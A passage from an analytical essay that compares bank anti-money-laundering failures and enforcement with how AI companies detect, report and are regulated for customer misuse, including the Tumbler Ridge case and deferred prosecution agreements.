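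After news reports exposed Tucker in September 2011, the bank closed the accounts in the tribal companies' names. But it left his other accounts open, opened new ones, and took in another $176 million from his business, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. It filed no suspicious activity report on him until prosecutors sent a subpoena in November 2013. By then the bank knew enough to act, so its failure was one of enforcement and reporting, for the sake of perhaps $2 million to $3 million a year.

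In February 2018, U.S. Bancorp signed a deferred prosecution agreement, a deal in which prosecutors file charges but later drop them if the company pays, reforms and complies. Including regulators' penalties, it paid $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). By then it had 228 people investigating alerts, about seven times as many as in 2012.

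As a crude estimate, assuming an investigator costs $100,000 a year, the caps saved about $20 million a year by avoiding the 196 extra staff, or about $100 million over the five years from 2009 to 2014. A bank that put its chance of a $613 million penalty below about one in six would have expected to save money by keeping the caps.

The punishment did not deter TD, which had studied the case. A senior anti-money-laundering executive at TD told an oversight committee that another bank, whose case matches U.S. Bancorp's, had "either ignored or discontinued that below the line threshold testing". She said that TD did such testing on every scenario, but TD had effectively stopped by the beginning of 2018 and tested only one of about 40 scenarios over the next five years.

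### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

TD and U.S. Bancorp were mainly saving on costs, while Danske Bank's Estonian branch had come to depend on the revenue. Danske, Denmark's largest bank, bought the Estonian business and its Finnish parent in 2007. The business came with 3,000 to 4,000 customers based outside Estonia, many of them in Russia, Britain and the British Virgin Islands. These non-residents generated 49% of the branch's profit before credit losses in 2007, 69% in 2011 and 99% in 2013, according to the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018) by Bruun & Hjejle, a law firm that Danske hired to investigate.

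Counting loan losses and recoveries, which came almost entirely from the branch's other customers, lowers the share for 2013 to 76%. Over the branch's whole life it was more than half, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* on Danske.

The entire branch earned 2.1% of Danske's profit before credit losses in 2013, so headquarters could have given up the non-resident customers with little effect on the group's profit. The branch's managers, however, would have lost nearly all their business. They also ran the controls, and the local AML staff weren't independent of them. A sales team or reseller at an AI company can likewise depend heavily on customers who break the rules even when the company-wide figure is low, as with Anthropic's 5% to 7%.

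About €200 billion passed through the portfolio from 2007 to 2015. Bruun & Hjejle expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious but had no accurate estimate. Over those nine years, the bank's direct gross income from non-residents was about 1.5 billion Danish kroner (€200 million), or about ten cents for every €100 that moved through. When a company earns such a small fraction of the money involved, the harm to outsiders can easily be many times its gain.

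The branch monitored payments mostly by hand. Headquarters had planned to move the branch onto the group's computer system, which would also have given it the group's monitoring, but dropped the plan in 2008 because it would "simply be too expensive". Some Estonian employees also helped customers hide who owned their companies, in some cases by creating shell companies for a "consulting fee".

Danske's later investigation gives a rare estimate of how much a company failed to report. Investigators examined the roughly 6,200 customers with the most warning signs and judged nearly all of them suspicious. During the years in question, the branch had filed suspicious activity reports (SARs) on only 653 of its non-resident customers, so it had reported at most about one in ten of the customers examined.

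Danske's headquarters had several chances to find out. Russia's central bank warned it in 2007 about transactions worth billions of rubles a month that might involve "criminal activity in its pure form". The Estonian regulator criticized the branch repeatedly. Danske mostly answered with reassurances from the branch itself, and an internal review in November 2013 praised the portfolio's "[e]xcellent compliance processes".

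In December 2013, Howard Wilkinson, who ran Danske's Baltic trading business from Tallinn, told his superiors that customers were using shell companies and giving false information. Danske sent its own auditors, who confirmed much of this within days, and one of them described a "fire raging". Danske then hired an outside investigations firm but canceled the contract after two senior executives objected, partly because they feared more "drama". At a board meeting in June 2014, the chief executive advised caution because there was "a lot of money" in the portfolio, as another executive recalled it.

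Danske wound the business down slowly, and the non-residents moved about $40 billion more through the United States from 2014 to 2016. The bank didn't tell any authority about Wilkinson's warning until the end of 2017. He had left in April 2014, four months after his first report, according to OCCRP, an organization of investigative journalists. His lawyer says Danske made him sign a restrictive nondisclosure agreement, according to the Whistleblowers Blog.

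After February 2014, better detection would have changed little, because headquarters already had the facts. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that Danske eventually pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the American banks it had misled about its controls, and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion. That is roughly eight times its gross income from the non-residents, but most of the executives who made the 2014 decisions had left long before the plea.

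### MoneyGram's sales department

MoneyGram earns a fee on each transfer, so its income resembles an AI company's per-token charges more closely than a bank's interest does. People hand over cash at one shop for somebody else to collect at another, and MoneyGram shares the fees with these shops, which it calls agents. Between 2004 and 2009, fraudsters persuaded people, many of them elderly, to send money to supposed relatives in trouble or to pay fees for prizes that didn't exist. Some agents knowingly took part in the fraud.

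MoneyGram admitted to the Justice Department in November 2012 that its fraud department had been identifying agents linked to fraud since at least 2003 and recommending that the company drop them. The company rarely did, because sales executives didn't approve. Fraud reports from customers in the United States and Canada rose from 1,575 in 2004 to 19,614 in 2008, and reported losses from 2004 to 2009 totaled at least $100 million. The rise may partly reflect business growth or more victims knowing how to complain, but the complaints named the outlets that had paid out the money, so MoneyGram had good evidence of where to act.

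The company forfeited $100 million and signed a DPA. In November 2018 it agreed to pay another $125 million for breaking the DPA. Weaknesses in its system for blocking suspect transfers had let through at least $125 million in further fraudulent payments between April 2015 and October 2016. The Federal Trade Commission also alleged that it had been slow to discipline agents with high levels of fraud. The clear evidence that sales executives protected agents comes from the earlier case, while the later one was more about software and slow discipline.

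An agent also brings in many honest transfers, which the company loses when it removes the agent. An AI provider faces the same choice with a reseller or a company that builds a product on its model, since closing that one account cuts off all the legitimate users behind it. Sales staff will be aware of the loss because it makes their targets harder to meet, and they will usually win the argument unless somebody with equal authority speaks for the victims.

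### Counterparts at AI companies

Most of these mechanisms could arise at an AI company, but there is little direct evidence that they have.

| Mechanism | Possible counterpart at an AI company | Observed or only possible |
|---|---|---|
| TD: budget stays level while business grows | Usage multiplies but the misuse team and its computing budget don't | Partly observed: xAI had two or three safety staff for most of 2025, though no budget freeze is known |
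| TD: whole types of payment go unmonitored | Some products or contracts get weaker monitoring | Observed, but openly: zero data retention (ZDR) limits comparison across requests |
| TD: accounts stay open long after the decision to close them | Banned customers keep access while staff work through a backlog | Only possible |
| U.S. Bancorp: staffing limits the number of alerts | The provider raises its threshold until reviewers can keep up | Only possible |
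| U.S. Bancorp: the bank stops tests that show what it misses | The provider doesn't sample accounts that raised no alert | Only possible: public ban counts come without a miss rate |
| Danske: one unit depends on risky customers | A regional sales team or reseller lives off customers who break the rules | Only possible |
| MoneyGram: sales executives block removals | Account managers delay bans of large customers or resellers | Only possible at model providers; Meta's enforcement staff consulted colleagues responsible for ad growth |

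The lack of direct evidence that AI companies under-detect misuse is weak reassurance. Prosecutors learned of U.S. Bancorp's caps on alerts and TD employees' jokes because they could demand internal records, and nobody has yet published comparable records from an AI provider.

The right remedy depends on the cause. At TD and U.S. Bancorp, the larger problem was the cost of looking for money laundering. As the earlier formula predicts, both banks would probably have skimped on it even if suspicious customers had paid them nothing. Taking sales staff out of decisions about bans would have helped at MoneyGram, but U.S. Bancorp would still have had too few investigators.

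### Where the comparison breaks down

All four companies had a legal duty to look for laundering, and the banks had examiners who checked on them. AI companies mostly set their own standards, so they might do worse. Examiners are also the reason so much is known about the banks, though they could miss problems for years. U.S. Bancorp began limiting alerts in 2004, and the OCC uncovered the practice in 2014, after a new examiner who had once worked at the bank took over. In between, the chief compliance officer and others kept it from the regulator. One of them described the AML programme as an effort to use "smoke and mirrors".

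Banks also send suspicious activity reports (SARs) to a government office that can combine them with reports from other banks. Investigators can measure a bank's failures by counting the SARs it should have filed but didn't. AI companies have no equivalent system for most kinds of misuse.

A payment also leaves a record of its amount, date, sender and recipient, which means much the same thing at every bank. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a programmer can write a precise rule for them. Prompts are much harder to classify, and two competent reviewers may disagree about the purpose of the same prompt. If a provider ran U.S. Bancorp's below-threshold test on its own traffic, the result would depend heavily on who reviewed the prompts.

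Banks keep their records for years, so U.S. Bancorp and Danske could go back and count what they had missed. An AI provider that deletes prompts after 30 days can review only the last month, and one that offers zero data retention can't review anything for the customers who have it. AI customers also have stronger privacy claims, because a record of someone's conversations with a chatbot can reveal far more than a bank statement. Large AI customers have negotiated exemptions from monitoring, which bank customers can't do.

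AI providers may have clearer evidence of misuse than banks have of laundering. A bank sees that money moved but often not why, and Bruun & Hjejle note that proving laundering usually takes more information than a bank has. An AI provider may see a customer ask for malware and the model write it. Providers can also use their own models to read alerts, which should make it cheaper to review ten times as many. A staffing cap like U.S. Bancorp's would then be harder to excuse, although providers would still have to pay for the computing and have people check the difficult cases.

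Prosecutors brought these four cases because the failures were severe, so the sample is also biased. The cases show how a company can come to miss crime, but not how common this is among banks. HSBC admitted in its 2012 settlement that its AML staffing was inadequate, so TD and U.S. Bancorp weren't the only banks with this problem.

### How much laundering the system stops

Even a bank that does everything the law requires may not stop much crime. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7% of the world's output. It estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of laundered money, probably around 0.2%. Europol, the European Union's police agency, later estimated that member states ultimately confiscated about 1.1% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014. Ronald Pol argued in 2020 that anti-money-laundering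 policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

These numbers are rough, because nobody can count criminal income directly, and an error in the total changes every percentage. They also measure only seized money. AML rules may deter some crimes, force criminals to use slower and more expensive methods, and give the police evidence for cases that end in prison without confiscation. Pol's comparison leaves most of that out. Still, the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more for the system to be taking a large share of criminals' money.

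TD's case offers some evidence that controls influence where criminals bank. Sze told investigators that he had tried many banks and chose TD for most of his money because it was by far the most permissive. About 70% of the cash that another network withdrew in Colombia came from TD accounts. In 2019, TD managers acknowledged that safeguards at other banks were pushing such customers toward TD. They discussed tighter rules but dropped them because of the effect on the "customer experience" and the extra staff needed. Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

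The other banks' controls had clearly worked for those banks. It is much less certain that they reduced laundering overall, because one large bank with weak controls could take the business the others refused.

The law also mostly penalises banks for inadequate programmes rather than for the laundering they miss. TD's fine depended on the number of days without an adequate programme, and would have been the same if the three networks had moved half as much money. This approach is practical because a regulator can inspect staffing, software and tests but can't observe all the crime that a bank misses. It also encourages banks to spend on whatever examiners will look at, including SARs that are of little use to the police.

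A correct detection could do more to stop misuse at an AI provider than it usually does at a bank. A bank's suspicious activity report only informs the authorities, who may never read it, and the customer can often keep using the account. An AI provider can immediately block a request or close an account, whether or not the police act.

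## Legal duties to look and to report

For most kinds of misuse, no law requires an AI company to look for the problem or report what it finds, although the company can ban a customer without waiting for the police. New legal duties meant to reduce under-detection can backfire. A company may be better off not looking if the law punishes it for whatever its own monitoring uncovers. If the law punishes only missed cases, the company may report so many harmless customers that the police overlook the dangerous ones.

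### When looking harder raises the penalty

The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen explained in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) why a company liable for its employees' crimes may choose not to look for them. Monitoring deters some crimes, which lowers the company's expected penalties. But it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the rest, because investigators can subpoena the company's records and employees can pass them on.

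Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, illustrate this with a small example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities discover each offense with a probability of 1/5. With monitoring, only three do so, but the probability of discovery rises to 1/2. If F is the fine for each offense discovered and M is the cost of monitoring, the company expects to pay:

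- without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × F = F
- with monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × F + M = 1.5F + M

Monitoring prevents two of the five offenses but raises the company's expected fines by half. Heavier fines make this worse, because monitoring adds $5 million to expected fines when the fine is $10 million per offense and $50 million when it is $100 million. If the company profits from the offenses, it also loses the profit on the two it prevented, just as an AI company loses its margin on a customer it bans.

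The result depends on how well monitoring deters offenders. If monitoring left one offender instead of three, expected fines would fall to 0.5F, and the company would choose to monitor if the fine were large enough.

AI providers are in a somewhat better position than the employers in this example. They aren't automatically liable for what their customers do, and they can close an account as soon as they find misuse, which limits the harm they might be held responsible for. But the outcome of a lawsuit may depend on what a company knew, and its alerts and reviewers' notes can prove that. U.S. Bancorp's staff had a similar worry about records when they kept the real reason for ending their below-threshold tests out of the minutes.

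### A lower penalty for companies that look

Arlen and Kraakman prefer a remedy with two levels of penalty. A company that monitors properly and reports what it finds pays the lower one, and any other company pays the higher one. Each penalty equals the harm from an offense divided by the probability of discovery. If each offense does $10 million of harm (an invented figure), their example works out as follows.

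| | No monitoring | Monitoring and reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Offenses | 5 | 3 |
| Probability of discovery | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Penalty per discovered offense | $50 million | $20 million |
| Expected penalties | $50 million | $30 million |
| Total harm | $50 million | $30 million |

Monitoring now saves the company $20 million, which equals the harm it prevents, so the company will monitor whenever doing so costs less than $20 million.

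The higher penalty may have to be larger still to make the company report an offense it has found. If it reports, it pays $20 million for certain. If it stays silent and the authorities have only a one-in-five chance of finding out, its expected penalty is $10 million. Reporting would be cheaper only if the penalty for hiding a known offense exceeded $100 million.

Lawmakers could go further and exempt companies that monitor well from all liability. That would also encourage monitoring, but these companies would have no financial reason to care about the remaining harm. An AI provider with a good detection team could, for example, release a product that suits scammers unusually well and pay nothing for the resulting harm.

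The remedy's main weakness is that a court or regulator has to decide what counts as proper monitoring. If the standard is too low, companies will monitor too little, and if it is vague, they may monitor too little or too much. Bank examiners have had decades to develop such a standard, but there is no accepted one for misuse of AI models. An authority could at least require some basics, such as regular below-threshold tests. Lawmakers can also get the penalties wrong. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that the American sentencing guidelines of their day, which reduced fines for companies with compliance programs, didn't give companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

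### Child abuse material

American law requires a company that becomes aware of suspected child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to NCMEC, the national clearinghouse for such reports, through a system called the CyberTipline. The same statute explicitly exempts companies from any duty to search for the material. A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offense.

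The search is voluntary partly for constitutional reasons. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, so if the law forced a company to scan its users' files, a court might treat the company as the government's agent and throw out any evidence it found.

This law avoids the worst of Arlen's problem, because a company that finds material and reports it isn't fined for having had it. But finding it still brings work and unwelcome publicity, while a company that never looks has almost nothing to report. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 2,000 companies had registered to make reports, just over 300 made any in 2025, and five of them made more than three-quarters of the reports. Only 78 companies had chosen to use NCMEC's list of digital fingerprints of known material. Some of the companies that reported nothing probably have little to find, but it's impossible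 to tell which ones from these figures.

A duty to report can still greatly increase the number of reports. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and to online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes. Trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*. Trafficking itself is unlikely to have grown twelvefold in two years, so companies had presumably been seeing many of these cases without reporting them. Some may now also report weak suspicions to be safe.

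### What the counts by AI companies mean

| Company | Period | Reports | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 2025 | More than 1.1 million | Possible abuse material in data for training AI models |
| OpenAI | January–June 2025 | 75,027 | Uploads and requests, across its products |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,597 | Reports across its platforms |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | 15,079 | Mostly uploads that match known material |

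NCMEC found that Amazon's 1.1 million reports, the largest number in the table, contained no information that anyone could use to find an offender or a victim. Amazon told Bloomberg that it took a "deliberately cautious approach" to scanning training data, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material*. Senator Chuck Grassley said that Amazon had intentionally designed its systems not to collect information about users (The Washington Times, 2026). Excluding Amazon's reports, about 182,000 of the AI-related reports in 2025 involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material.

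Companies also use the "Generative AI" box on the CyberTipline form differently, as Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. One company may tick it because a user asked a model for abuse images, and another because it found old abuse photographs in a training set.

The number of reports a company files depends heavily on its detection methods. Hash matching produced 12,614 of Anthropic's reports, or 84%, and a classifier that looks for new material produced another 2,018. If Anthropic had switched off hash matching, which the law allows, its total could have fallen by more than four-fifths with no change in what users uploaded. Anthropic describes these tools as running on its own services, so the total may be a poor measure of what customers upload when they reach Claude through another company's cloud.

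OpenAI made 947 child exploitation reports in the first half of 2024 and about 80 times as many in the first half of 2025, according to TechStory's *OpenAI Reports Record Surge in Child Exploitation Flags for 2025*. The company attributes part of the increase to its investment in reviewing and acting on such material. Its products and user numbers also grew. A company that improves its detection and reports what it finds will have a higher count, so regulators who treated a high count as evidence of an unsafe product would discourage companies from looking.

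Outsiders can judge the quality of reports more easily than they can interpret the number of reports. In 2025, more than half of the reports from Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI lacked enough information for NCMEC to determine where the offense took place. NCMEC notifies companies whose reports consistently lack useful information, and it saw significant improvements from Amazon and xAI in early 2026.

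### Crying wolf

Amazon chose to report widely, but the law can also push companies to do so. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006) models a bank that the government fines only for failing to report a transaction that later turns out to be money laundering. The bank pays nothing extra for reporting an innocent customer. It has imperfect evidence of whether a customer is guilty, and the government sees only whether the bank filed a report.

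Suppose that 1,000 of a bank's 100,000 transactions are laundering, and that its signal is right 90% of the time. The bank will mark 10,800 transactions as suspicious, of which 900 are laundering, and 89,200 will look innocent, of which 100 are laundering. Suppose also that each report costs $50 to file and the government uncovers one in ten unreported cases. Because 8.3% of the suspicious transactions are laundering, reporting one saves the bank money on average if the fine for an unreported case exceeds about $6,000, while for a transaction that looks innocent the fine would have to exceed about $446,000.

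With any fine between those amounts, the bank reports only the suspicious transactions. If the government has time for 1,000 investigations, it finds about 83 launderers. With a fine of $1 million, the bank reports every transaction, and the government finds about 10 launderers in 1,000 investigations, no more than if it had picked transactions at random.

Takáts proposes lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, to discourage useless ones. He also argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more. More investigation already makes it riskier for a bank not to report, and raising the fine too would push the bank to report too much.

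In the United States, fines and reports both rose after the Patriot Act of 2001, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This fits the model, but prosecutors may also have been busy with terrorism cases. Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections, with other banks as a control group. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authority followed up, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. Inspectors can examine how a bank reaches its decisions, so the bank has less reason to report everything to avoid a fine for one missed case.

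In Takáts's model, a bank's reports lose their value because the bank can't explain how suspicious it is. An AI provider could also avoid part of this problem by sending the conversation that worried its reviewers, but a fuller report exposes more of an innocent customer's private life.

A company can avoid the fines and the reviewing by refusing a whole class of customers, which bankers call de-risking. Suppose a small money-transfer business earns a bank $500 a year in profit but brings a 0.1% chance each year of a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is $1,000 a year, so the bank expects to lose $500 a year on the business, even if the business is honest. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many such businesses, including Dahabshiil, which handled a large share of the money that Somalis abroad sent home.

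AI companies could treat security researchers, biologists or small foreign firms in the same way. This would improve the companies' misuse figures but harm people who had done nothing wrong. A company loses only a small margin on each of these customers, so it has little reason to find out which ones are honest.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded many others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Ali's *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

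In this case detection worked. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account in June 2025 after the user described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees then reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). The Logic, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that they discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but told nobody outside the company. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, it wrote that it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. It contacted the police only after the shooting.

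This was a failure to report, and no public evidence shows that revenue influenced it. OpenAI had already given up any revenue from the account when it banned it. The case is still relevant to under-detection because it shows how much can depend on a threshold that a company sets for itself. A company that requires a threat to be imminent can decide not to report someone who is months away from acting. The ban was also a weak safeguard, since the shooter had a second account.

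After Canadian ministers summoned its executives, OpenAI promised to notify the police of credible threats even when the user names no target or time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. OpenAI said it would have referred the account under its new rules, but it didn't answer when Global News asked exactly when those rules took effect.

A lower threshold can also lead companies to report many innocent users. Suppose 50 of a service's 500 million users are planning an attack, and its reviewers report 45 of them along with one in every 100,000 other users. The police would receive about 5,045 reports, and fewer than one in a hundred would concern a real attacker. The others might be about novelists, angry teenagers, or people who had confided a violent thought and wanted help with it. Michael Geist (2026) therefore argues in *More Transparency Not Police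 Reporting* that Canada should make companies disclose more about their safety practices before it makes them report more users.

Canadian law has changed more slowly than OpenAI's policy. On June 10, the federal government introduced a bill that would create a new online safety regulator and bar children under 16 from social media (Karadeglija, *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots*, 2026). The bill would also require chatbots to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence (Global News, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

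The province sued OpenAI in California in September, and Sharma said the company had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). She also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Outsiders therefore still have to rely largely on OpenAI's description of what its reviewers saw.

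### Duties in force in December 2026

| Place | Duty to look for misuse | Duty to report it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No general duty | Known child sexual abuse material, enticement and trafficking; in California, the gravest safety incidents at large developers |
| European Union | No general duty to monitor users, but makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks | Suspected crimes that threaten life or safety, for services that store users' content; serious incidents involving the most capable models |
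| United Kingdom | Services on which users share content or search the web must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | Child sexual exploitation content, for services on which users share content |
| Canada | No general duty | Child sexual abuse material, for internet services |

American sanctions law comes closest to a know-your-customer duty. A company can be penalized for serving a sanctioned person even if it didn't know who the customer was, so it has a strong reason to check. Arlen warned about this kind of strict liability, but the incentive works here because checking a name against a list prevents the violation instead of merely recording it.

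The EU's Digital Services Act has the rule that best fits a case like Tumbler Ridge. A hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life must promptly inform the authorities, even if the crime is only likely to happen. How far this rule covers private conversations with a chatbot is unsettled. Anthropic publishes reports under the act only for certain Claude.ai features that it considers within the law's scope. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but mainly after the harm has happened.

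The British Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, left a gap for chatbots that neither search the web nor let users share content with one another. In early 2026, the government announced plans to close it. Canadian privacy law lets companies disclose personal information in a life-threatening emergency, so OpenAI could have called the police in 2025, but it had no general duty to.

Canada's Bill C-34 was not yet law in the autumn of 2026. The Department of Justice Canada's statement on the bill, *Bill C-34* (2026), tabled in October, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects. In November, *Mark Carney’s Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users* (LeBrun, 2026) reported that a growing number of groups thought the government's legislation went too far.

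None of these laws requires an AI company to report a customer who runs an ordinary romance scam. The Chinese dating apps built on Claude took money from thousands of people, and Anthropic could legally have closed the accounts without telling anyone.

### Bank-style rules for AI

Several proposals would extend KYC checks to AI. Microsoft suggested in 2023 that providers of powerful AI services should know who their customers are, and Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar scheme that year for companies that rent out computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later.

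Identity checks would work best against people who open many accounts. They would hinder the proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and might have stopped the Tumbler Ridge shooter from returning under the same name. They are less effective against a customer who plans misuse but has genuine identity documents. Danske's Estonian branch kept files on its customers, but many of them used shell companies to hide who they were.

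The cost depends on whom the rule covers. A simple $2 check on 500 million casual users would cost $1 billion, while a thorough $100 check on 300,000 business customers would cost $30 million. The privacy objection is also much stronger for casual users. A dissident or an abused spouse may have good reasons to use a chatbot anonymously, and stored passport scans attract thieves. In 2025 hackers may have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photographs from a contractor for Discord, a chat service. Limiting checks to large API customers and the most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced biology, would avoid much of the cost. It would also miss cases like that of the consultant in Mali, who needed only one subscription.

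A reporting system modeled on the SAR would let one office connect accounts at different providers, which no company can do alone. But Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months. At that rate, reporting every ban would produce nearly 23 million reports a year, compared with about 4.6 million SARs from all American financial institutions in fiscal 2023. The system would therefore have to cover only serious categories, such as credible threats to life, weapons work and large frauds. The office would also have to sort the reports it received. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025 and escalated about 53,000, roughly one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

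The biggest flaw in a duty to report known misuse is that a provider can avoid it by knowing less about how customers use its models. The duty would make zero data retention more attractive, along with designs like Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which send the alert to the customer. Lawmakers could counter this by also requiring providers to test how much misuse they miss, and by reducing penalties for those that test and report honestly.

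Of these proposals, a narrow duty to report serious threats has the strongest evidence, because the trafficking figures suggest that companies report much more when the law requires it. The evidence for broad KYC rules is weaker. No country has tried either across AI services as a whole, and banks' experience shows that the number of reports can grow for years without much effect on crime.

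## Deferred prosecution agreements and outside monitors

When American prosecutors catch a large company breaking a legal duty, they often settle through a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), as they did with U.S. Bancorp and MoneyGram. Unlike a fine, a DPA lets prosecutors dictate how a company looks for crime, but there is little good evidence on how well this works.

### From charge to dismissal

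Prosecutors usually investigate with the company's help and negotiate with its lawyers. They then file a charge in court together with the agreement. The company signs a statement of facts and promises not to contradict it in public. It pays a fine, forfeits money connected with the crime, or both. It also commits to specific reforms over several years. Sometimes it must also hire a monitor, an outsider who checks the reforms and reports to the prosecutors.

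If the company keeps its promises, prosecutors ask the court to dismiss the charge when the agreement ends. If prosecutors decide the company has broken its promises, they can extend the agreement, demand more money or go to trial, where they can use the company's signed admissions against it.

| Outcome | Charge filed | Conviction | Role of an American judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Yes | No, if the company complies | Approves the delay of the trial |
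| Non-prosecution agreement (NPA) | No | No, if the company complies | None |
| Guilty plea | Yes | Yes | Accepts or rejects the plea and passes sentence |

Most publicly held companies that federal prosecutors punish sign a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) or a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), according to Arlen in *Prosecuting Beyond the Rule of Law*. Yet Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Criminal Law and Corporate Enforcement Developments in 2025* (2026) reports that 76% of corporate outcomes in 2025 were guilty pleas, 11% were DPAs and 8% were NPAs. Both can be true if most companies that plead guilty are small or privately owned.

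American judges can do little about a DPA they dislike. A court has to approve the delay because the law otherwise requires a speedy trial, but in 2016 an appeals court held that this doesn't let a judge reject an agreement for being too lenient. British judges have more power. Under a 2013 law, they can approve an agreement only if it is in the interests of justice and its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate, and they must give their reasons in open court. The British scheme covers only organizations, and only listed economic offenses such as fraud, bribery and money laundering.

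### HSBC's five years

HSBC, then Europe's largest bank, signed one of the best-known DPAs in December 2012. Its American subsidiary had far too few anti-money-laundering (AML) staff from 2006 to 2010, and gave Mexico its lowest risk rating until at least 2009. The subsidiary therefore failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC Mexico, and drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through it, according to the Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. HSBC also let through about $660 million in payments that American sanctions prohibited, many with the names of Iranian or other barred parties removed.

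HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties, which together equaled about 34 days of its 2012 pre-tax profit of $20.6 billion. It had already replaced almost all of its senior management and taken back bonuses from its top anti-money-laundering and compliance officers. During the five-year agreement, it also had to defer part of its most senior executives' bonuses.

In 2015 prosecutors told the court that the monitor, Michael Cherkasky, had found progress but thought it too slow, and that managers in HSBC's American investment bank had resisted critical internal audits. HSBC told investors in early 2016 that he had found possible cases of financial crime and had significant concerns about whether the bank would be ready on time.

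The public never saw the monitor's full findings. Judge John Gleeson had ordered the government to file the first annual report, which it did under seal in April 2015. Hubert Dean Moore, an HSBC mortgage customer, then asked for a copy of the 1,000-page report. Gleeson ruled in January 2016 that the public had a right to see a redacted version, remarking that a judge is not "a potted plant", according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Second Circuit Ruling on HSBC Deferred-Prosecution Agreement Suggests Judges Are Potted Plants*. HSBC and the government appealed, arguing that bank employees would be less open with a monitor whose reports became public and that criminals could use the report to find weak spots.

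In July 2017 the appeals court sided with them, holding that a judge can't supervise how a DPA is carried out without some sign of impropriety. It concluded that the report therefore played no part in the court's work and the public had no right to it (Junck, Maalouf and Krakaur, 2017, *Second Circuit Upholds Prosecutorial Discretion in Deferred Prosecution Agreements*). The objection about criminals has some force, but it doesn't justify withholding the whole report. Publishing the number of alerts HSBC left unreviewed, for example, wouldn't have taught anyone how to avoid triggering one.

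The agreement expired in December 2017 and prosecutors had the charges dismissed, but Cherkasky's team kept working at the bank for British and American regulators. The following month, HSBC signed another DPA and agreed to pay $101.5 million because its currency traders had misused clients' confidential information. They did so in 2010 and 2011, before the first agreement, so the case doesn't show that HSBC reoffended under supervision.

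### Standard Chartered's extensions

Standard Chartered, a British bank, signed a two-year DPA in the same week as HSBC and forfeited $227 million for breaking American sanctions, mostly on Iran, between 2001 and 2007. In December 2014, prosecutors extended the agreement by three years because the bank's sanctions controls still fell short and they were investigating possible later violations. They extended it several more times. In April 2019 the bank admitted to a further conspiracy, covering 2007 to 2011, and signed an amended agreement for another two years. It paid American and British authorities about $1.1 billion in total.

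The two-year agreement had lasted more than eight years. The repeated extensions kept pressure on the bank and eventually led to a much larger penalty, which a single fine in 2012 would not have done. But prosecutors never took the bank to trial, even after finding that its earlier admissions had covered only some of its crimes. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they would also get more time.

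### Evidence on repeat offending

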